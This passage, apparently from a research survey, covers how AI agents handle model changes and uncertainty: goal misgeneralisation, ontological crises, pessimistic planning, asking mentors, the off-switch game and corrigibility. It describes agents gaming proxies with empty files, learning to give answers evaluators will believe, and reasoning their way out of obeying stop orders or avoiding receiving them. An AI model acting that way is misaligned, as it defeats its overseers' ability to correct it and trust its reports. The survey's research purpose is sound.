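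Nayebi's theorem assumes that the environment never changes, so it shows what a competent agent knows about its present environment, not how it would handle a different one. It also shows only that the agent knows probabilities, which may not be enough to explain a surprise. Suppose an agent knows that its script and a slower method each lose the logs on 5% of servers. If the script loses a server's logs, the agent can't tell from these figures whether the slower method would have saved them, because both methods might fail on the same servers. To work that out, it needs structural equations as well as probabilities.

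### Safety while the agent recovers

Yang's agent noticed a change within 1,000 frames, but its performance was still far below normal after 90,000 frames. Most of the danger therefore comes during recovery, when the agent keeps acting on a policy it learned in a different world. A faster detector would shorten this period very little.

A fall in simulation only lowers a score, but Domberg and Schildbach also tested their method on a real car, one-tenth of full size, after training it entirely in simulation. The car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. It drove stably after about eight minutes of retraining and matched its simulated reward after roughly another half hour. In a separate simulation, a four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg stumbled and sometimes fell for about four minutes before it walked steadily again. One run never stabilised, and the system eventually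 stopped the attempt.

Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, which rules the method out for many real uses. They also argue that when an agent should stop adapting depends on its situation. An inspection robot with a damaged joint only has to learn enough to limp to a safe spot and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could damage the factory. No mechanic will come for a rover stuck on another planet, so it may have to keep trying.

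Retraining during operation can be worse than doing nothing. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) changed the physics of a simulated four-legged robot mid-run. They compared a frozen policy, the same policy with continued training, and the frozen policy with small corrections added to its commands. The third system learns its corrections during the run, keeps them within a fixed limit, and scales down any that work against the original command. None of the three uses a world model. The table shows the average total reward over 30 trials.

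| Change | Frozen policy | Continued training | Frozen policy with limited corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at 76% strength | 9,562 | 8,651 | 13,520 |
| 15% more mass | 18,411 | 14,432 | 20,150 |
| 2.1 times the friction | 17,233 | 9,470 | 18,783 |

Continued training came last every time, although its results with weak motors varied so much that the difference from the frozen policy means little. Limited corrections apply the idea of minimal change to actions instead of beliefs. They work only while the old policy is still roughly right. If a change made the old commands dangerous, Jayasinghe and colleagues' limit would keep the robot too close to them. Training a policy in advance on varied physics can also work better than correcting one later, and a policy trained this way scored 18,260 with weak motors.

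Another approach is to become more careful when a change is too big to absorb. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, has a driving agent forecast how far traffic conditions will shift in the near future, A. From its training, the agent also has an estimate C of the largest shift from which it can recover safely in time. It normally accepts any action whose predicted risk is below a limit τ₀. When A exceeds C, it lowers the limit to

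τ = τ₀ − λ × (A/C − 1)

where λ sets how sharply it reacts. Suppose τ₀ is 0.20, λ is 0.20 and the forecast shift is one and a half times what the agent can handle. The limit falls to 0.10, so the agent rejects a lane change with a risk of 0.15 that it would otherwise have made. It takes the least risky acceptable action instead, or a cautious fallback if no action is acceptable.

Tomashevskiy tested this method in a simulated motorway merge where the traffic kept switching between regimes. It reduced safety violations mainly in the short periods right after a switch, when an unadapted agent is most dangerous. Its weakness is that it reacts to forecasts, and nothing in the recent traffic would predict a burst tyre. After the burst, the agent would forecast no further change, so the formula would keep the limit at its normal level while the policy was still wrong for a car with three good tyres.

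In such a case, an alarm from the world model could lower the limit and keep it low until the prediction errors settled. The agent could also penalise unfamiliar actions when it plans, or halt and leave the retraining to an operator, which Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest for robots that work near people and for agents that handle money. The agent with the log servers can halt between any two servers with almost no disruption, but an agent driving a car on a motorway has to use the same doubtful model to predict what will happen if it stops.

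## What happens to an agent's goals when its model changes

Designers usually state an agent's goal in the terms of its causal model, so a revision of the model can alter those terms or remove them. Suppose the agent with the log servers scores each plan by the number of old logs that end up in the archive:

U = number of files f for which Old(f) and InArchive(f) are both true

The company then replaces the archive folder with a storage service. After some surprising results, the agent adopts a new model, which could affect its goal in several ways:

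- The new model may split a term. The service keeps the list of file names apart from the files' contents, so Listed(f) and Stored(f) take the place of InArchive(f).
- It may merge two terms. The archive and the old log folder turn out to be two views of the same disk, so there is no longer any difference between a file being in one and being in the other.
- It may drop a term. The service cuts files into blocks and keeps one copy of each block, however many files share it. A model that predicts the service well might have variables for blocks and none for files.

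After the split, the agent could count files that are listed, stored, or both. These counts match in every situation the old model could describe, but they differ when a file's name is listed and its contents are gone. An agent that counted listed files could get a perfect score by creating empty files with the right names.

Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by making utility one of the variables in the causal model. Their governor can change his mind about how bounties affect the number of cobras, but every model he might adopt still includes a utility for him to maximise.

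### Carrying a goal into a new model

The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontology here is the agent's model of its environment, and the crisis is that a goal defined in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, the new model may contain no atoms for that definition to refer to.

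The paper's solution is to translate states instead of rewriting the goal. A map φ gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ of the old one. The agent then scores new states by their old counterparts:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U(s′), summed over the old states s′

The agent therefore predicts with its new model and evaluates with its old one. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction, and looks for a pair that makes each model a good simulator of the other. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new transition probabilities for an action, the maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible and for every action,

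ψ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ and φ T₁ ψ ≈ T₀

In the first condition, the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the action's effect with the old model and translates the prediction back. This result should match the new model's prediction. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent's sensors will show. A search program adjusts the translations in both directions to reduce the total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with Kullback-Leibler divergence.

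In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the same map applied to another goal, standing one step from the right end.

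| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Score for "right end" | Score for "one step from right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over cleanly. The other goal gives the middle cell half the full value because the old model had no middle cell, even though the agent may know exactly where it is. The maps are also imprecise about movement there. A step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, but mapping the step through the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of 72%.

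The method is ad hoc, as de Blanc acknowledges. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Another limit is that the map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on why someone chose the goal. One programmer might have chosen the fourth cell because it was the end of the corridor, and another because there was a door three steps from the left. Both would have written the same utility function, but in the longer corridor only the first would want the agent in cell 5.

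Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing in every model. But de Blanc objects that these readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that an agent may manipulate them. For example, an agent whose goal is defined by a directory listing could fill the directory with empty files.

### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a change of model "model splintering" when it leaves a concept or goal with several reasonable extensions that agree on the old cases but not on the new ones. Adding detail to a model does not always cause splintering. If the new model also recorded each file's owner, the goal would carry over unchanged. Even the split into Listed and Stored would be harmless if the service never lost any contents.

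Some concepts are sure to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions, which relate a concept to a set of observations:

- Redundancy: each observation is enough on its own to determine the concept.
- Mediation: once the concept is known, the observations provide no further information about one another.

Every large portion of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of distant portions are independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a concept with both properties can be recovered from any other model that makes the same predictions about the observations and whose hidden variables explain how those observations are related. They also prove that no other concepts have this guarantee. An agent's goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature may therefore survive the move to quantum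 physics better than you would expect of a goal that refers to atoms.

"In the archive" met the redundancy condition while the archive was an ordinary folder, because seeing a file's name and opening the file gave the same answer about whether the file was there. With the storage service, a listed file may fail to open, so the two observations can disagree. The old and new models also make different predictions about those observations. The theorem does not cover that case, so its guarantee does not apply to the kind of surprise that made the agent revise its model.

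### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without revising its model. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent usually still found its way around, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem), which was the wrong goal if the designers wanted lines.

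This resembles splintering, because "yellow line" has split into a colour and a shape. But the ambiguity was there throughout training, since the reward never distinguished the two. The problem can also occur without surprising the agent. If the agent's model correctly predicts every move through the maze, the agent has nothing to revise, so none of the methods for responding to surprises would apply.

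Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of choice on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find either one coloured shape or two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, so the agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, so designers can't assume that agents will resolve an ambiguity the same way.

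Brown and Young also found that a goal from the first stage of training still influenced agents after three million steps of training on a different goal. So retraining an agent after a shift may leave part of its old goal in place.

Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when training rarely separates the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner of 99% of its mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which standard training failed in this task until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In a similar task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough to separate the two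 in 1% of the mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method in which a second program picks the training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation. In practice, the method worked in the corner task when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the best possible scores were wrong.

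The method needs a correct reward for the unusual cases. That reward is easy to provide when the cheese is in a new place, but nobody has decided how many points to give for a file that is listed but has no contents.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals call for the same behaviour in every training condition but very different behaviour elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without an ontological crisis.

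Close supervision may also fail to reveal that a language-model agent is pursuing the wrong objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that rating each step of a model's reasoning can expose mistakes early, mainly in mathematics, but that the evidence does not show that it detects a wrong objective over a long task.

### How the revision rules treat the goal

An agent that changes its model as little as possible keeps most of the terms in its goal. For example, it might keep InArchive and add an exception to its laws for archived files that can't be opened. The goal still gives every outcome a definite score, but it counts unreadable files as successes. InArchive was a good proxy for what the company wanted only while every listed file had contents, and the agent keeps using it after that stops being true.

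The article *ontology identification* describes an extreme case, in which an agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The agent's designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and allow the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can form is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. Its goal is still well defined, but now refers to diamond in an imaginary universe outside the simulation.

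People may do something similar on a smaller scale. The essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* argues that we keep our everyday picture of ourselves, other people and objects, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. We therefore don't have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. The essay suggests that this habit may not work in a future where, for instance, one person has a vast number of copies.

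Replacing the whole model can improve an agent's predictions but leave it without a usable goal. The same essay describes a robot that collects spare change around a house until a prankster swaps its everyday model for particle physics. The robot's utility function requires coins and furniture as inputs, so the program crashes. A crash is easy to notice, but if the goal could be interpreted in several ways, the robot might adopt one interpretation and keep working, and its owner might not find out for a long time.

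*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward an agent plans with is systematically biased, a more accurate transition model helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, an agent whose reward is the number of listed files does more harm once it understands the storage service well enough to create them easily.

Choosing the most plausible model does not settle what the goal means either. Observations can show how often the service lists a file but loses its contents, but not whether such a file should count as archived. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, learning what something is made of should not change how much we value it. Someone who values subjective experience should still value it after learning that people are made of parts. This is a reason to keep looking for a translation when a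 term disappears, but it doesn't determine which translation to choose when a term splits.

### Asking what the goal meant

Further experiments with the storage service can't show the agent what people want, so the obvious step is to ask them. The colleague who set the log task could probably answer at once that the company keeps old logs so that auditors can read them, which means empty files don't count.

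Some questions, however, are ones the designers have never settled. *Ontology identification* gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. If the designers had never heard of neutrons, the agent would have to ask them whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and they would have to make a new decision. The article compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. People who know all the relevant facts still disagree about that question. *Ontological crisis in humans* considers it possible that no principled translation of human values exists.

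The agent also has to know whom to ask. If its goal defines its programmers in terms of the old model, revising that model may leave it unable to identify them. But an agent whose goal has misgeneralised may have no doubts, and so no reason to ask anyone.

The people an agent asks will often depend on it to tell them what has changed, such as which files have lost their contents. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on an agent's answers cannot guarantee honesty if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situations outside training. Even if all the feedback during training is correct, the agent may learn to give the answers the evaluators would believe. The colleague with the log servers can guard against this by opening a few of the files.

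## Acting cautiously or asking a human while the model is in doubt

After one empty archive, the agent with the log servers gives a 15% probability to the idea that somebody has changed its script. An agent that planned with its most plausible model alone would still move on to the second server. Whether it should do so depends on what it could gain or lose there. Suppose a run is worth 1 if the script is unchanged, because it frees disk space, and −20 if the script now deletes files, because the company loses that server's logs. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of running the script is then

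0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 20 ≈ −2.2

The agent should therefore do nothing, even though the script probably works. With these payoffs, it should run the script only if the probability of a change is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a colleague can read the script and tell for certain whether it deletes files, and the interruption costs 0.3. The agent runs the script only if the colleague approves it, so asking is worth

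0.85 × 1 − 0.3 ≈ 0.55

Asking is better than both alternatives here, but not at every probability of a change. If that probability were below 1.5%, the agent would do better to run the script without asking, because the expected loss that asking could prevent would be smaller than the loss from interrupting someone. If it were above 70%, approval would be so unlikely that the agent should leave the logs alone without asking.

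Real colleagues make mistakes. If the colleague is wrong with probability e, whether or not the script works, the value of asking falls to

0.85 × (1 − e) − 0.15 × 20 × e − 0.3

This reaches zero when e is about 14%, and above that, doing nothing is better than asking. The limit depends heavily on which kind of mistake the colleague makes. If they sometimes approve bad scripts but never reject good ones, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 18%. If they sometimes reject good scripts but never approve bad ones, asking is worthwhile until they reject about 65% of the good ones.

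These figures cover only the second server. If one reliable answer resolves the doubt for all eleven, asking is worth about 9. An agent that judged each run separately would therefore ask too rarely.

### Planning for the worst credible model

Designers can seldom list every bad outcome in advance, let alone put a value on each. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore describes an agent that plans for the worst case among the models it finds credible. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

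If β is 0.8, the agent with the log servers collects only the model in which the script is unchanged, so it runs the script. If β is 0.9, it also collects the model in which the script deletes files. Running the script then has a worst-case value of −20, so the agent leaves the logs alone.

The worst-case rule uses probabilities only to decide which models to collect. With β at 0.95, the agent would refuse a run with a 6% chance of a loss of 0.1 and accept one with a 4% chance of a loss of 1,000. Designers therefore have to consider the stakes when they set β, although they don't have to describe the disaster.

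Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor who can choose an action for it. The mentor is either a person or an existing system that people trust. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, in proportion to how likely it considers each one. It works out how well that mentor would do in that world, and asks for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible in this framework.

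Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect, the probability that the agent never brings it about before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the ratio of a "doom" model's prior probability to w. The doom model matches the true one exactly until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the doom model is always in the agent's collection, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another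 plan or asks a human.

This proof works even if nobody knows which event to worry about, but the required β can be very close to 100%. If the true model has a prior of 1% and the doom model is a thousandth as probable as the true one, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would make the true model more probable and so lower the required β.

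The theorem also covers harmless events. The agent has never run its script on the second server, so with β close enough to 1 it would probably leave that step to the mentor too. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every novel disaster may therefore need help with nearly everything new, at least for a long time.

The agent's models may depend on the whole history, so one of them can describe a script that works until Tuesday and then deletes files. But the guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates. Including every computable model would make this a mild assumption, though no real computer could work out the resulting beliefs. Cohen's later doctoral thesis (2023) defends pessimism as a route to safe agents when they can quantify their uncertainty well. An agent that has just seen something all its models ruled out would struggle to do this.

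### Staying near familiar states

A learned world model gives one prediction and no list of rivals, so there may be no set of credible models to plan against. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, instead penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar states. They train a second network on the same images as the world model and have it compress each state and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar states well and strange ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The planner then minimises

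cost = distance of the final state from the goal + w × sum of the reconstruction errors along the way

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushed small particles, pushed a rope, or picked up and placed a cloth. They kept the training sets small so that the world model would have gaps. The table shows the average distance from the goal across five scenes.

| Task | w = 0 (no penalty) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
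|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Jing and Boularias's main results use the best penalty weight for each task, which cut the distance by 7%, 27% and 42%. Some of that may be luck, since there were only five scenes, but on all three tasks a single weight of 0.25 gave better results than no penalty. Results got worse when the weight was too large, perhaps because the penalty outweighed the planner's goal.

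The penalty makes the agent avoid situations where its model has little data, but it gives no protection when familiar actions have new effects. If the agent with the log servers used this method, its outdated model would predict the most familiar result, a full archive, so the planner would add almost no penalty for running a script that now deletes files.

### Learning when to do nothing

An agent can also judge its situation and abstain if that situation is too unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this in a simple setting. On each of T rounds, the agent sees a list x of n numbers describing its situation. It can abstain, which is always worth 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing is worth at most 1, but its value has no lower limit.

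Learning is possible because the agent knows that the policy has a positive value at the origin, which represents completely familiar conditions, and that the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between two situations.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T and divides it into small cubes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits until the results in a cube show, allowing for chance, that committing there does harm, and then it abstains in that cube permanently. With 1,000 rounds and an L of 1, the radius is about 6.9, so the loss from a single mistake can't be much more than 7, which is bad but tolerable over that many rounds.

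They prove that if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round (its shortfall from always making the better choice) falls towards zero as T grows. Total regret grows roughly as

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (probability that a situation lies outside the trusted region)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the first term. The second term is the price of abstaining in unfamiliar situations where the policy would have worked.

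They also prove that sometimes no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret. Suppose an agent has T rounds and every situation lies at distance T from the origin. Committing there might always be worth 1, or it might be worth 1 − LT. Abstaining doesn't reveal which is true. If T is 1,000 and L is 1, one experiment could lose 999, while never experimenting could forgo 1,000. An agent whose whole environment has changed at once faces the same problem.

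Liaw and Plaut's positive result doesn't cover changes during the run. If somebody edits the log script halfway through, committing becomes harmful even on the most familiar server. The algorithm has to detect this from new losses while its average still includes the earlier successes.

Abstention also requires a safe default. The servers' disks are filling up, and if each full disk meant a loss of 5 for the company, doing nothing would be worth −5, and running the doubtful script, at −2.2, would be better.

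### Mistakes that an agent can't learn from

An agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which actions are irreversible without taking them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 on every step, and action *b* leads to a "trap", a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe first move, so no algorithm can do well in both. Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt.

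Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such curiosity can lead to an agent's destruction. They consider agents guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance from wherever they are, in any computable environment. Such an agent can't rule out that trying something once more would bring maximal reward for ever, so it has to keep trying everything. If no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever, every possible event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. An agent in charge of the log servers would sooner or later run even a script it was almost certain would delete the logs.

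A person who already knows which action is the trap can break this deadlock. The agent then needs a rule for when to ask.

### Rules for when to ask

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how an adviser behaves in it. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that hypothesis, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action, the agent lets the adviser choose.

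For the log servers, the agent considers two hypotheses, that the script is unchanged and the colleague would run it, or that the script deletes files and the colleague would never run it. The second has a 15% probability, which is too high to dismiss, so the agent lets the colleague decide whether to run the script. If the colleague runs it, the agent rules out the second hypothesis at once.

Kosoy assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action. Even if the adviser is otherwise quite poor, the agent learns to act almost optimally. If the planning horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on the agent's average regret falls tenfold, while the bound on the number of questions it asks grows only about tenfold. But quadrupling the number of hypotheses makes both bounds at least eight times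 larger.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent, Mentee, that asks a mentor to take over when it expects to learn a lot from this. It estimates how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor would change if the mentor took over for the next few steps. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, it asks less and less, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

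The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where every trap was but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three agents designed to explore everything, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor. The test doesn't show what happens when the mentor is sometimes wrong.

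When Mentee isn't asking, it maximises expected reward, so only its exploration is safe. It also ignores the stakes when deciding whether to ask. Learning for certain whether the script has changed would give the agent about 0.6 bits of information, the same amount if the server holds the only copy of the logs as if it holds a folder of duplicates.

All these agents need probabilities over models, which are usually too expensive to calculate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity instead. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, and m(x) and m(x′) are the mentor's actions in them, then

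|safety of m(x) in x − safety of m(x′) in x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where safety is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step.

Even so, an agent that rarely asks isn't safe in general. The counterexample divides situations into many small regions, where the right action in one region gives no clue to the right action in the next. Suppose there are 100 regions and L is 1. An agent that guesses will be wrong about half the time, and each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 400 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over 10,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. An agent could ask once in each region, but in the counterexample the number of regions grows faster than the number of questions. Any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though its mentor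 never would.

The result improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn from examples. As the run gets longer, the amount by which the agent's total probability of a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's then shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn a high reward and whose actions affect which states they reach. Their algorithm works as follows:

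1. A learner uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. The agent looks for the most similar unfamiliar state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that state is too far away, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it acts on the prediction.
4. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, to keep training the learner.

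An agent can fall short of its mentor by choosing worse actions in the same state, or by drifting into worse states. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, as they define it, keeps both shortfalls small. Over T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the bound on average regret falls at about the same rate. The table shows the result for a million steps, ignoring constants.

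| Dimensions needed to describe a state | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, a billion steps would reduce the share only to 39%. The bound assumes the worst case and no data at the start, so a practical agent that began with records of the mentor's work might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

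The rules respond differently to the same empty archive.

| Agent | It asks when | After one empty archive |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than its own worst-case plan | It may well ask if β is above 0.85 |
| Kosoy | Some surviving hypothesis implies that the adviser would never do this | It asks |
| Cohen and colleagues | It expects to learn a lot from the mentor | It is more likely to ask than before |
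| Plaut and colleagues | The state is far from comparable states where it asked before | It depends on how the agent describes the state |

The last entry matters most after a shift. If the agent describes each server by its disk usage and number of logs, the second server looks much like servers where the mentor ran the script safely, so the agent doesn't ask the mentor. If the description also includes the result of the last run, or a hash of the script's text, the same server looks new. Designers can make this agent more careful by including in the description anything that could reveal a change in how an action works.

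### The off-switch game

All these agents ask because they expect to benefit. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same reasoning to an agent that a human may want to switch off. A robot has three choices. It can act straight away, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose its action and wait, leaving the human free to stop it. The action has a value U for the human, which the robot doesn't know. If the human knows U and allows the action only when it is positive, the choices are worth

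act: the average of U

switch off: 0

wait: the average of max(U, 0)

Waiting for the human can never be worse than acting or switching off, because the human prevents the bad outcomes and allows the good ones. For the log script, acting is worth −2.2, switching off 0 and waiting 0.85. Subtracting 0.3 for the colleague's time gives the earlier figure of 0.55.

The robot's incentive to wait comes entirely from its uncertainty. If it is certain that U is positive, it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and does worse by waiting for a fallible one. The game's designers conclude that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

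The robot in the original game is unsure what the human wants, while the agent with the log servers is unsure what its script does. The same calculation applies to both, but an agent has more reason to keep asking about goals than about facts, because it can often resolve doubts about a script by testing, which can't resolve doubts about what people want.

### Obedience under a wrong model

The case for waiting depends on the agent's uncertainty being sensible. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines robots that learn a person's preferences from their orders and obey only when they judge that the order serves those preferences. Such a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, and still achieves more for the person than one that follows every order.

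Suppose the agent with the log servers counts only the files listed in the new storage service and has no way to represent whether anyone can open them. A colleague who has seen unreadable files tells it to stop using the service. In the agent's model, stopping can only reduce the number of archived files, so the order looks like a mistake.

The paper suggests that designers who want a robot to err towards obedience can give it a richer model than they think it needs. The robot can also treat its own disagreement with an order as a warning. If its features are adequate, it should nearly always obey a person's first order, because with so little other evidence it will usually infer that the person has preferences that make the order sensible. If it would disobey even then, its model is probably missing something, and it should be more obedient. This test could help the agent with the storage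 service, provided that the agent receives the order before it becomes very confident in its own view.

### When there is nothing left to ask

Another objection is that this kind of deference is temporary. An agent that asks in order to learn will stop once it believes it has learned everything the human can tell it. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent's conclusions are still wrong at that point, people can no longer correct them, because the agent already has an explanation for their objections.

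Suppose the agent had started with the lower prior of 0.01%, and so puts the probability of a changed script at only 0.2% after one empty archive. A colleague who is wrong 5% of the time then looks at the script and tells the agent to stop. The agent calculates that the order is probably a false alarm, because the probability of a changed script is still only about 3%. That is below the 4.8% at which it should stop, so it runs the script. If the right prior was 1%, the order should have raised the probability of a changed script to 78%.

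An agent that defers to humans should arguably stop once its model is accurate. *Should Robots be Obedient?* concludes this for the long term, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than blind obedience. In the theorems about mentors, it is likewise a success when the agent's questions become rare. This argument is persuasive if the agent has found the truth, but an agent with a bad prior can feel just as certain.

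Another reply is that an agent in a changing world should never finish learning. If the agent allows for a 1% chance that somebody edits the script before each run, it won't give up 0.3 to ask every time. But it will obey the colleague's order to stop, because the order raises its estimate of that chance to about 16%. This works for the kinds of change the designer thought to include.

The designer can also require the agent to obey any order to stop, whatever the agent calculates. When the script is fine, a colleague who is wrong 5% of the time would block some good runs, for an average loss of 0.05 per run. When the script deletes files, the rule would reduce the average loss by 19 per run. The rule is therefore worthwhile if the true probability of a change is above about 0.3%. It helps only if somebody notices the problem and gives the order. It doesn't make the agent ask, and an agent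 that believes an order is mistaken would still have a reason to avoid receiving it.

### When the human is surprised too

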